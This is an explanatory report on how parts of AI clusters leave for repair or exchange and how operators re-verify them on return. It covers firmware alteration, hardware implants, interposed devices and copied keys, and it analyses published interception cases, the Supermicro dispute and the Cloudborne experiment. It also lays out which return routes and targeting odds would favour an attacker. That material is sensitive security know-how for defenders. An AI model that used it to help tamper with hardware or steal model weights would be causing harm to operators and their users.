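# Re-verifying servers, GPUs and switches after repair, exchange and field service

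## How parts leave an AI cluster for repair and what comes back

An AI cluster is a large group of servers on a shared fast network, used to train AI models or run them for customers. The biggest clusters hold 100,000 or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and at that size something fails every day. A restart clears many faults, but others need a replacement part. It may come from a shelf in the same building, a vendor's warehouse or a repair workshop, and the failed part usually goes the other way.

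Repair affects security as well as uptime. Before a server enters service, its operator tests it and records what is in it, but a repair can unintentionally invalidate those checks. While a part is in transit or in a workshop, or while a visiting technician has the server open, someone outside the operator's control could physically alter the part or load software onto it. Any such period is a *custody break*. Re-verification means checking, after a custody break, that the part is the right one and runs the right code before it returns to service.

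### The parts of a server, a rack and a switch

AI clusters are usually built from eight-GPU servers, which engineers also call nodes or hosts. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations report from a Korean infrastructure software company, describes a cluster of 63 such servers. Each has eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece, two terabytes of main memory and eight 400-gigabit network ports for traffic to other servers, with a separate network for storage. The eight GPUs share one large board, the baseboard, and exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. The server also contains ordinary processors (CPUs), memory modules, drives, network cards, fans, power supplies and a *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small computer that manages the server even when its main processors are off.

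Many of these are *field-replaceable units*, parts designed to be swapped in the data center. NVIDIA's list of spparts that customers can buy for the DGX A100, an older eight-GPU server, includes fan modules, network cards, drives, power supplies and memory modules, but not GPUs. An AI server can have more than 100 replaceable parts, including cables, according to 최 (2026), *고장 난 GPU, AI가 먼저 원인 찾는다⋯구글, 서버 수리시간 18% 단축*, a news report on Google's repair software.

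A rack-scale system spreads the same kinds of parts across a whole rack. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. The rack also holds nine NVLink switch trays, and all the trays share power shelves, coolant pipes and copper cabling at the back. Technicians remove a whole tray at a time, so a fault in one GPU can send four GPUs, two CPUs, several network cards, some drives and a BMC out of the building together.

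A network switch contains a small control computer, power supplies and fans, as well as the chip that forwards traffic. Its front panel has sockets for transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light. NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines* lists switches that run a full operating system, such as Cumulus Linux or SONiC, and simpler ones for InfiniBand (a type of network common in AI clusters) that run only firmware.

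Firmware is code that is stored in a part and runs regardless of the server's operating system. It leaves with a part sent for repair and may have changed when the part returns. Operators mostly notice firmware when it causes faults. In *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024) traced some slow or failed jobs to firmware on GPU boards, network cards and the PCIe switches that connect cards inside a server. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) at Meta blame a firmware bug for solid-state drives that suddenly stopped accepting any writes.

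| Part | Found in | Carries firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU module or eight-GPU baseboard | Server | Yes, in the GPUs, the NVLink switch chips and the board's own controllers |
| Motherboard and BMC | Server, compute tray | Yes, the boot firmware and the BMC's own software |
| Compute tray | Rack-scale system | Yes, in nearly every major component on it |
| NVLink switch tray | Rack-scale system | Yes |
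| Network card | Server, compute tray | Yes |
| Solid-state drive | Server, compute tray, some switches | Yes |
| Power supply | All three | Often, in a small controller |
| Memory module | All three | No program of its own in most cases, but a chip with identity and timing data |
| Fan | All three | Usually none |
| Network switch | Network | Yes, from boot firmware up to a full operating system |
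| Optical transceiver or active cable | Network | Usually, in a small controller |
| Passive copper cable | Network | None, though many have a chip with identity data |

### Acceptance testing and why its result lapses

Operators run acceptance tests on new hardware before using it for work. Staff check the delivery against the order, install the firmware versions they want, and then run the machine under heavy load while measuring the speed of its GPUs, memory and links. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a system in which each server goes through a full or quick validation before the scheduler may assign it to a job. Microsoft's engineers added this step because many training jobs on new types of accelerator failed within their first 5 to 20 minutes, which suggested that some servers were faulty before the jobs began.

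Operators repeat such tests on machines already in service. Meta (2025) runs directed tests during firmware upgrades and hardware repairs, and covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. IBM runs light tests alongside customers' jobs and heavier ones on idle machines. The heavier tests are needed because, as Gershon and colleagues found, the first two levels of NVIDIA's diagnostic tool miss corrupted GPU memory, and the third requires exclusive use of the GPU.

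All of these tests look for faults. A pass shows that the parts and code in place at the time worked. To rely on that result later, the operator must also assume that nobody has changed anything since. After a break in custody, the operator can no longer assume this, so the old result no longer applies, even if the same serial number comes back. Repeating the test would show that the part still works, but a part with a hidden alteration would normally pass too, because anyone who wanted covert access to a machine would take care not to affect its performance.

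Checking the code inside a part requires other evidence. Many chips now contain a *root of trust*, a chip or circuit that holds the keys and first code on which all later integrity checks depend. When the device starts, the root of trust computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware and can sign a report of it with a key that never leaves the hardware. This signed report, called an *attestation*, states the device's identity and the firmware it is running. The operator compares the report with the expected values. The comparison is only as reliable as the root of trust, and a report on one chip doesn't cover other components on the same board.

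### Five routes

A faulty part normally goes back to a vendor under a *return merchandise authorization* (RMA), the vendor's approval to send it back for repair or exchange. In an *advance exchange*, the vendor ships a replacement before receiving the faulty part. In *depot repair*, the part goes to a vendor's or contractor's workshop, then returns to its owner or joins a shared stock. Some faults don't need an RMA because staff can fix the machine in place or use a *spare pool* of working parts or servers that the operator keeps ready. When a fault can't be traced to one part, the whole machine goes back to its integrator, the company that assembled it. The durations below for depot repair and integrator returns are rough estimates because contracts vary.

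| Route | Who holds the part | For how long | Does the same unit return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in place | The operator, though a vendor's technician may open the machine | Hours, or days if a part has to arrive first | Yes, often with a new part inside |
| Swap from on-site spares | The operator | Minutes to hours for the swap, after perhaps months on the shelf for the spare | No. A spare takes over, and the failed part leaves by another route |
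| Advance exchange | Vendor and carrier, first for the replacement and then for the failed part | A day or so until the replacement ships; the failed part leaves for good | No |
| Depot repair with return of the same unit | Carriers and a workshop | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Return of a server or tray to its integrator | Carriers, the integrator and sometimes the makers of the parts inside | Weeks | Usually the same chassis, with some parts changed |

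One failure often involves two routes. A technician swaps in a spare from the pool to return the server to service, and the failed part goes to the vendor, which sends a replacement to refill the pool. Months later, that replacement goes into another server. By then few people will remember where it came from, so its history may be lost unless the pool's records include it.

An operator that gets its own unit back may have a *baseline* to compare it with, which is a record of the part's identity, components, firmware and appearance from when the part was still trusted. The operator has no baseline for a replacement, and everything it knows about that unit's past comes from the vendor.

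### Exchange under NVIDIA's terms

NVIDIA is the best-documented case because it publishes its support terms. Troubleshooting comes first, and NVIDIA opens an RMA only after one of its engineers has confirmed that the customer has a valid support contract and that the fault requires an RMA. For data center GPUs, NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023) requires the customer to rule out software and configuration problems and then run a field diagnostic on the suspect board. The board's memory error correction must be on, and NVIDIA refuses claims for failures that appear only when it is off.

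Custody can break during troubleshooting, before anyone unplugs anything, because an outside party may be able to load code onto the machine. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which cover the company's own-brand data center systems, customers agree to give NVIDIA the access it reasonably requires, including remote access to the servers concerned. NVIDIA may also supply diagnostic software to run on them.

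After approving an RMA, NVIDIA ships a replacement by the next business day, possibly before receiving the failed unit. NVIDIA decides whether to replace a part or the whole product. The customer then has ten days from delivery to hand the failed unit to the carrier in the packaging NVIDIA provides. If it misses the deadline without an extension or a waiver, it must pay list price for the replacement. The customer has the same ten days to examine or wipe the failed unit, or to determine whether it may release the unit at all (customers can pay for the right to keep parts that hold data). A faster option aims to deliver the replacement within four hours. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* attributes this to more than 50 service centers worldwide, so the replacement may have spent time in a regional stockroom. In some countries, an agent provides the service instead of NVIDIA.

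The DGX terms let NVIDIA use "new or refurbished parts or units" at its sole discretion, so a customer on standard terms cannot insist on a new replacement. A refurbished unit may well have been used in another customer's data center. The customer also cannot insist on getting its own unit back, because NVIDIA promises only reasonable efforts to repair *or* replace it. An operator that wants its own units repaired at a depot and returned will have to negotiate for that.

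NVIDIA also sends engineers to the site, within four hours or on the next business day depending on the contract. It dispatches the engineer once the customer has the replacement part, so the part arrives by carrier and waits at the site until the engineer installs it. A DGX customer may swap parts that slide out without opening the case, but if the customer removes the original case to service the machine, the support contract is void. For a fault deep inside the chassis, the practical choices are therefore to bring in a technician or ship the machine out for repair.

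Many clusters use NVIDIA GPUs inside servers from other makers, which makes the return path longer. Under NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), NVIDIA helps diagnose such a GPU, but if the hardware is at fault, the customer must process the RMA through the server's maker. The part may pass through two companies and their carriers, while the operator has a contract for the exchange with only one of them. NVIDIA exchanges its own network hardware directly, on the same next-day and ten-day terms. Customers without a support contract get a one-year warranty on switches, adapters, cables and transceivers, and NVIDIA ships the replacement once the failed unit arrives.

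Amazon Web Services (AWS) does much of this work itself. Amazon describes a network of "reverse logistics hubs" that take in racks from its data centers after staff have cleared them of customer data. Technicians break the racks down into components, inspect them for damage, make minor repairs, clean them and test them. GPUs, switches, power supplies, memory modules, fiber optics and AWS's Nitro cards, which handle security and networking functions in its servers, can all be reused. Working parts go back to data centers. Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that makes the Nitro cards, also supplies the rigs used to test them.

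Under Amazon's arrangement, parts do not go to a vendor's depot, and data centers do not receive refurbished units of unknown history. Parts must still be transported to and from a second site, where many people handle many parts. The tests Amazon describes check function and physical damage, as acceptance tests do. A repaired card can go to any data center that needs it, so the receiving site is in much the same position as a customer receiving a card from a vendor, except that its own company has all the records. Few operators could copy the model in full, because few design their own cards.

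### How many parts move

Most published figures count interrupted training jobs. The best known come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, and attributes about 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, singles out 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory, on 16,384 GPUs. Over a full year that comes to

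(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09

or about nine events per 100 GPUs. At the same rate a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 9,000 a year, or 25 a day. If every one of them ended in an exchange, 9,000 GPUs would go out to a vendor each year and 9,000 others would come in. As an estimate of exchanges this is a ceiling, and probably a high one.

An interruption means only that a job stopped. In most large training runs, all the GPUs work in lockstep, so one fault can stop the whole job. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, separates failures after which training can resume on the same GPUs from those that first need a reset, repair or replacement. It cites ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs, and a study of 256 GPUs, where restarts resolved 73 percent. The two rates differ widely, and neither can safely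 be applied to another cluster.

A reset often fixes even the more serious failures. Lablup's table of NVIDIA error codes lists a reboot as the remedy for a GPU that has dropped off its server's internal bus, and a GPU reset for two kinds of NVLink error. Degraded PCIe links were the most frequent problem at IBM, and resetting the device fixed at least 95 percent of them. The same machine can also fail repeatedly before anyone finds the cause. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

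Counts of actual replacements are much lower. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) followed 128 second-hand GPUs for a year and logged 58 hardware incidents, eight of which ended in a replacement: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. For Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, Zeoli reports six replaced GPUs in total, or 0.36 percent a year for the A100 and 0.82 percent for the newer H100. On 100,000 GPUs, those rates would mean 360 to 820 replacements a year, or one or two a day. But the H100 rate is based on only two replacements in 146 days, and an academic machine with many small jobs may not wear its GPUs as a months-long training run does. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a study of the same system, projects that a larger cluster would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to keep running through GPU failures, so GPUs can evidently be out of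 service often but seldom need replacing.

Meta's newer data are mixed. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. GPU memory caused 155 of the 678 interruptions and GPU compute faults caused 50. With eight GPUs to a server, that is roughly three interruptions from these two causes per 100 GPUs a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. But for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, which is nearly three times as many per server as on the smaller job. If the mix of causes stayed the same, GPU and GPU memory faults would again stop a job about 24 times a day, so the old ceiling still looks usable.

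The figure could still be too low for two reasons. A vendor may replace a whole board or server because of one bad GPU, so the healthy parts on it leave as well. Technicians also sometimes pull the wrong part, and then have to repeat hours of tests. Google built its diagnostic system, HardwareDx, partly to avoid this. In a trial that included 225 repairs of H100 machines, HardwareDx cut the average repair time by 18.3 percent, 최 reports. Pulling the wrong part is also a security problem, because it can needlessly break the chain of custody for a working part.

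In IBM's paper, Gershon and colleagues counted hosts that crashed, which averaged about 2 percent a month over two years and reached 5 percent at worst. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as 2 to 5 percent of nodes suffering a hardware failure each month, but the count excludes GPUs that failed without bringing down the host. The main cause of crashes was the baseboard, followed by NVLink and its switches, and in both cases the server left the cluster, mostly for the vendor to fix or replace. Failed memory modules also crashed hosts, but IBM's own staff could replace those. At eight GPUs per host, 100,000 GPUs fill 12,500 servers, and 2 percent would be 250 crashes a month, or about eight a day. This is a fairer guide than the Llama 3 figure to how often a vendor works on a whole server, though it is somewhat too high because it includes the memory failures.

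Operators keep spare machines to cover for those under repair. IBM kept about 10 percent of its nodes as a buffer. At Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio, more than 11 percent of the accelerators had failed or were idle as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). With a buffer of that size, an operator can hold a returned server for a day of checks without stopping a job.

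Fault types vary between fleets. In maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) found 41 percent hardware faults, 46 percent software faults and 13 percent problems with the building or its environment. GPU memory was the leading cause in Meta's recent run. NVLink was the leading cause in Lablup's cluster, though the sample was small, with 17 failures in 55 days. On Delta, other GPU hardware errors were more than 30 times as common as memory errors. An operator who uses another company's list of causes to stock spares or plan inspections may prepare for the wrong parts.

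Individual switches and links rarely fail, but a cluster has many of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's monthly rates: 0.057 percent of the links between a server's network card and its rack switch fail, and 0.051 percent of rack switches crash or hit a critical error. With one such link per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 57 link failures a month, or nearly two a day. A thousand rack switches would have about six crashes or critical errors a year. An optical link has a transceiver at each end and a fiber between them, and any of the three may be at fault. In an older ByteDance breakdown that Lablup reproduces, network cards that disappeared from the system made up 5.7 percent of faults and active optical cables 0.9 percent.

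These network figures also measure failures rather than swaps. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for its fleet separately from its training-failure rate. An operator needs the swap rate to staff its re-verification work, and will have to get it from its own repair records, because the estimates above for GPUs alone differ by a factor of more than ten.

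## What can be altered while a part is out of custody

The number of parts that move determines how much re-verification a cluster needs, and the checks have to look for anything someone could have done to a part while it was away. They could have altered its firmware, replaced or added a component, placed a device on a connection between two components, or copied secret keys. An *implant* is hardware or firmware that someone has added or changed to gain covert access or control.

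### Five classes of tampering

| Change | Most exposed parts | What an attacker could gain | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | BMC, GPU module, network card, switch control board | Control beneath the operating system, which survives a reinstall | Attestation, or comparison with the vendor's firmware |
| Substituted component | Optical module, power supply, network card | A part prepared in advance, inside the target's machine | Signed identity, serial numbers, component lists |
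| Added component | Motherboard near the BMC, switch control board, network card, power supply | Access that survives new firmware | Comparison with images of a good board |
| Device on a connection | Links between the GPU module, CPU, BMC and network card | Data passing between components that are themselves intact | Physical inspection |
| Copied keys | BMC, switch control board, network card, GPU module | The means to log in or impersonate the part later | None on the part itself |

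Altered firmware is the most widespread risk, because most of these parts carry firmware and changing it doesn't alter how the board looks. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in devices that connect to the nervous system, makes the general point that someone with brief physical access can overwrite firmware or read out keys without leaving obvious traces.

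In a server, the BMC is the most valuable target. It must be able to reinstall the whole machine, so it can reach the server's files, memory and firmware and send data to an outside network, as the firmware security company Eclypsium points out. *LightsOut* (2026), a conference talk on BMC flaws, lists 2019 work in which a researcher read a server's main memory from its BMC. In an AI cluster, that memory may contain training data, source code or passwords for other systems.

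Firmware on a GPU module runs even closer to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because GPU memory holds them while the model runs. An eight-GPU server like those in Lablup's cluster has about 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for a complete copy of many large models, though in a big training run each server may hold only part of the model. Altered firmware on a network card could copy or redirect its server's traffic, and on a switch control board it could do the same for every server attached to the switch.

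Optical modules and power supplies are less useful to an attacker. All the data on a link passes through the optical module, but its small controller is far too slow to sort through it, so the more likely harm is that the link fails at a bad moment. A power supply could do physical harm. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a report on documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, describes an internal wiki of the US intelligence agencies that lists places to hide an implant. According to one entry, a power supply could damage the motherboard or start a fire. The entry for GPUs mentions only that they could scan the computer's screen. That is out of date for AI servers, which often have no screen and whose GPUs hold the model.

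Some attackers may want to change a model rather than steal it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports Eclypsium's argument that tampered firmware could subtly bias a running model, for example toward writing insecure code. Eclypsium sells firmware checks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. The experiment needed no altered hardware, and any operator would notice such a large drop. A slight bias would be harder to notice, but producing one would also be more difficult because the attacker would have to know which of billions of weights to change.

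Attestation can reveal altered firmware in a part that has a root of trust. For other parts, the operator has to compare the stored firmware with the vendor's copy or reinstall it. Reinstalling fails if the altered firmware skips the update but reports that it succeeded.

Substituting a component takes less skill. The usual motive is money. Counterfeit chips already reach global distribution channels, as Osborne notes, and a dishonest workshop could keep a good part and return a worn one. An attacker who wanted access would save time by preparing the substitute beforehand. Optical modules, power supplies and network cards are the easiest to swap because they unplug. A GPU or BMC that proves its identity with a key inside the chip is hard to imitate, but a counterfeiter can copy the serial number in a power supply or optical module, so that number proves little.

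A component added to the board may keep working after the operator has reinstalled all the firmware. Attestation can also miss it, because attestation covers only part of the board. To find it, the operator has to compare the board with images of an unaltered one or, once the component is active, notice unexplained network traffic.

The extra circuitry can also be inside a chip. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) put such circuitry into wireless devices with AI accelerators and recovered the weights of four models through a hidden channel. The result applies only partly to data center servers. They normally communicate by cable, so the weights would have to leave over a network the operator can watch. A repair workshop also can't add circuits to a finished chip, but it could fit a replacement chip that already contains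 them.

A device inserted into a connection can read or change data passing between two components. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites an attack in which researchers with physical access to a GPU's PCIe connection extracted entire models from the unencrypted traffic. The chips at either end are untouched, so both would pass attestation. Encrypting the connection makes intercepted data useless, and recent data center GPUs can encrypt traffic to and from the CPU. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that these protections "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". Where the traffic is unencrypted, finding the device depends on physical inspection.

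Copying a part's keys leaves the part unchanged, so examining it can't rule out that they were copied. An attacker could use the passwords and certificates stored on a BMC or switch to log in to other machines that accept them. An attacker with a chip's identity key, which researchers have extracted from some processors, could make a different device pass as the original. The operator can replace passwords and certificates but not a key fused into a chip, so the remedy in that case is to stop trusting the chip. One warning sign is the same identity appearing in two places at once. Unlike the other changes, copying keys helps the attacker even if the part never comes back, so a failed unit that leaves for good is still a risk.

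### The five routes from the attacker's side

Except when the goal is to copy keys, tampering helps an attacker only if the altered part reaches the building the attacker is targeting. The attacker therefore needs to know where the part is going, have enough time with it, and be confident that the same unit will arrive.

| Route | Does the attacker know the destination? | Time with the part | Does the altered unit reach the target? |
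|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in place | Yes | Minutes to hours, perhaps with staff watching | Yes |
| Swap from on-site spares | Yes, with access to the storeroom | Possibly months | Yes, but the attacker may not know when, or in which server |
| Advance exchange | For the replacement, only once the vendor assigns it to an order | A day or so in transit, or longer in the vendor's stockroom before the order exists | The replacement does; the failed unit does not return |
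| Depot repair with return of the same unit | Yes, from the repair paperwork | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Return of a server or tray to its integrator | Yes | Weeks | Usually, unless the integrator replaces the altered part |

Depot repair with return of the same unit suits an attacker best. The paperwork gives the customer's name and the serial number, the workshop has a legitimate reason to open the unit and replace chips, and a two-week stay surprises nobody. A return to the integrator is similar, except that more people handle the machine and one of them may remove the altered part by chance. A visiting technician has direct access to the target but little time.

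A refurbished unit from a shared stock is harder to aim. Suppose that a customer receives a share *s* of the units a depot ships, that staff pick units at random, and that an attacker alters *n* of them. The chance that at least one reaches the customer is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

A single altered unit has a 5 percent chance of reaching a customer that takes 5 percent of the depot's stock. To have a 90 percent chance of getting at least one to that customer, the attacker would have to alter 45 units, and about 43 of those would go to other customers, any of whom might discover the change. The largest operators get much less protection. If one of them takes half the depot's output of some part, altering four units gives the attacker a 94 percent chance.

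Random selection stops helping once the vendor puts an address on the box. A carrier's employee or an intelligence service can then pick out the shipment, although next-day delivery leaves little time to tamper with it. An insider at the vendor who chooses which unit goes to which customer could also defeat the random selection. Criminals already intercept these shipments, and Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports thefts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, some of them using hacked accounts and false GPS signals. Those thieves want to sell the hardware, and a theft is more obvious to the customer than a day's delay for tampering would be.

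An operator that negotiates to get its own units back therefore makes them easier to target, but it can also compare them with their baseline when they return. How worthwhile the arrangement is depends on whether anyone makes that comparison.

### Intercepted shipments

The strongest public evidence of tampering in transit is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal article from the US National Security Agency that Snowden leaked. It describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets around the world and took them to a secret location. There they installed "beacon implants", which later contact the agency over the target's own network, then repacked the devices and sent them on. According to the article, such operations were among the most productive of the agency's hacking unit.

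In one case, a beacon first made contact several months after delivery, so an operator that checked the new part's traffic for only a day would have missed it. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a fuller version of the article, which names the customer as the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. The agency knew beforehand that the devices would go into the company's internet backbone. The mobile phone network turned out to use the same backbone, so the agency got access to that network too.

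The Intercept describes another success from a 2013 slide, in which the NSA intercepted an order from a Chinese manufacturer for a network that carried classified phone calls. The agency had studied how the target bought its hardware and expected to use that knowledge again. The files also contain weaker evidence about other countries. According to a source with only indirect access, French intelligence supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004.

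These cases involve new equipment, but a replacement sent under an RMA travels the same way, in a box with the customer's address on it. The US Defense Department evidently saw repair as part of the same problem, because its classified 2011 cyber strategy listed "service", between manufacture and distribution, among the points where an adversary could subvert a supply chain. Besides intercepting parcels, the NSA had agents in China, Germany and South Korea working on "physical subversion" of networks and devices, according to The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014).

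Cisco, whose boxes appeared in the leaked photographs, responded by sending some equipment for its most sensitive customers to unrelated addresses to hide where it was going. Its security chief, John Stewart, described the practice in The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* reports that Cisco loses control of a box once a carrier has it, a limit Stewart admitted, and that the risk for most customers is pretty low. An AI operator could do the same with network cards or GPU modules, but it would be harder with a full rack, which needs a loading dock and a crew.

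### The Supermicro dispute

The most famous allegation of hardware tampering is still unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, relying on 17 anonymous sources, reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on motherboards made for Supermicro, a US server company, and that Apple and Amazon were among almost 30 companies affected. The chips supposedly let attackers in through the BMC. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that a US telecommunications company had found an implant in a Supermicro server's network hardware. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), a security firm had noticed that one server appeared on the network as two devices.

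Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the October story, and US and British security officials said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro (2018) then told customers that an outside firm had tested a representative sample of its motherboards, including the type in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Supermicro did not name the firm or publish its report, but Fortune (2018) cited a Reuters report that the firm was Nardello & Co.

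Bloomberg returned to the subject in *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), which drew on more than 50 interviews. Its three main claims were that in 2010 the Pentagon found code in the startup firmware of thousands of Supermicro servers that sent data about its networks to China, that in 2014 Intel traced a breach to a firmware update from Supermicro's website, and that in 2015 the FBI warned companies about added chips on Supermicro boards. Several former officials and executives gave their names this time, but those who spoke about the chips were mostly repeating what an agency, a colleague or a client had told them.

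In its reply, Supermicro (2021) said no customer or government agency had ever told it of such chips. The NSA stood by its 2018 statement that it was "befuddled" by the original story, and said it could not confirm that the Pentagon incident had occurred. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, asked why no spy chip had turned up in public in more than two years.

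The three claims need to be judged separately. Intel confirmed that in 2014 it had found and dealt with a problem in another company's software on two of its systems, without loss of data, so the update story has some support from the victim. Bloomberg has produced no board or laboratory report that outsiders could examine to check the claim about added chips. Supermicro's audit doesn't settle the question either. Robertson and Riley wrote that only small batches of boards had the chips, which a sample could easily miss, and the company did not answer when they asked who had chosen the sample. Even if both stories were entirely true, the tampering would have happened during design or manufacture, or through a download, and not during a repair.

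### A changed server that came back: Cloudborne

The closest published parallel to a repair loop is an experiment by Eclypsium, which tested whether a customer of a bare-metal cloud, which rents out whole physical servers, could leave altered firmware behind for the next customer. In 2018 its researchers rented a Supermicro server from IBM's SoftLayer service and noted its serial numbers. They made a harmless one-bit change to a comment in the BMC's firmware and added an administrator account on the BMC. Then they returned the server and kept renting machines under another account until they got the same one back.

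IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but left the changed firmware, the BMC's logs and its main password in place. Eclypsium named the weakness Cloudborne and published it in February 2019. IBM rated it low severity. Eclypsium called it critical but acknowledged that IBM appeared to be fixing it.

This experiment involved no real attack and covered one type of server at one provider. It showed that a reset can remove the settings an administrator would look at but leave the firmware unchanged. A refurbisher who wipes drives and restores default settings could likewise leave altered firmware on a BMC, and the machine would look clean to the next customer. Eclypsium also chose a data center with few servers of the type it wanted, because a small pool made it easier to get the same machine again. A small stock of spare parts gives an attacker the same advantage.

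### Trackers and unofficial repair shops

Two Reuters reports from 2025 show that it is feasible to open and rework AI hardware outside the maker's control, although neither describes sabotage. In August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers diverting them to China. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (Nation Thailand, 2025) describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The sources were anonymous and did not know who had installed the trackers or where. Dell said it was unaware of any such program. If the account is right, someone added devices to AI servers between the factory and the customer. One source had seen images of resellers removing trackers, so people who look for them can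 find them. But a tracker can be as large as a smartphone, and a spy agency's implant would be much harder to find.

An operator can't assume that only the manufacturer knows how to rework a board without breaking it. NVIDIA may not repair restricted GPUs in China, so about a dozen small companies do it instead, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One firm in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800), and tests them in a room with space for 256 servers. People in this trade have no access to NVIDIA's own repair centers, but they can diagnose faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, take an H100 board apart, replace components and return it in working order for a small fraction of its price. Nothing in the report suggests that these firms tamper with what they repair.

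### How likely is an implant?

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a case of an implant being added to a server during repair. The nearest precedent is from the Cold War, when a Xerox technician reportedly fitted a camera inside the Soviet embassy's photocopier.

Sceptics think the absence of known cases is informative. Joe FitzPatrick, who trains hardware security specialists, argues in Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* that researchers often see modified game consoles and card skimmers but have never seen a hardware backdoor deployed in a server. FitzPatrick estimates that a server motherboard has at least tens of components with firmware, hundreds of other active components and thousands of passive ones, and that a thorough search can cost six or seven figures. Most organizations would do better to spend the money on fixing ordinary weaknesses that an attacker would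 try first.

NCC Group's *Much ado about hardware implants* points out that leaving old, flawed firmware on a BMC is simpler than adding a chip and looks like carelessness if anyone notices. According to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC flaw to its list of actively exploited flaws in 2025. The flaw lets a remote attacker create an administrator account without a password.

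This argument is weaker for well-defended targets. An attacker must reach a BMC's network before exploiting it remotely, and NCC Group concedes that large companies with mature security are unlikely to leave that network open. The NSA used supply-chain operations for such cases, described as "isolated or complex networks" in a 2007 presentation quoted by The Intercept. A 2009 US intelligence estimate predicted that adversaries would turn to these costly methods because of added security on classified networks. By that logic, an AI company that closes off the cheaper routes makes the expensive ones more attractive to a government that badly wants its models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly treats hardware backdoors as a minor worry in most settings but a serious one against the most capable states.

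The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 2009 estimate was, by its own account, uncertain because victims did not report incidents and the technology to detect tampering was lacking. Trammell Hudson, a firmware researcher, told The Intercept he was puzzled that so few firmware attacks had come to light. He suggested that the industry is bad at finding them or that attackers save them for a few chosen targets. Both could be true, and under either explanation the small number of known attacks would not reassure an operator that expects to be targeted.

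For most operators, altered firmware deserves the most attention, because an attacker can make the same change in a workshop or over the network, and the same checks can find it either way. Searching for added hardware makes sense for an operator whose models a foreign state would put great effort into obtaining, starting with units that were sent to a depot under the operator's name and stayed there for weeks.

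## Recording, wiping or keeping a part before it leaves

When a unit comes back from a depot, the operator can compare it only with what staff recorded before it left. Copying keys from a part leaves no trace, so any keys on it need to be useless before it goes out. The operator is responsible for both the recording and the keys. Under NVIDIA's DGX terms, the customer must remove software and data before a repair or return, and accepts that the product may not be restorable to its original condition afterward. Keeping the failed part instead avoids most of this work, but the operator usually has to pay for the replacement.

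### The departure procedure

Staff should finish troubleshooting and get the RMA approved before wiping a server, because wiping erases logs that the vendor may want. In an advance exchange with NVIDIA, they have to complete the remaining steps within the ten-day return window.

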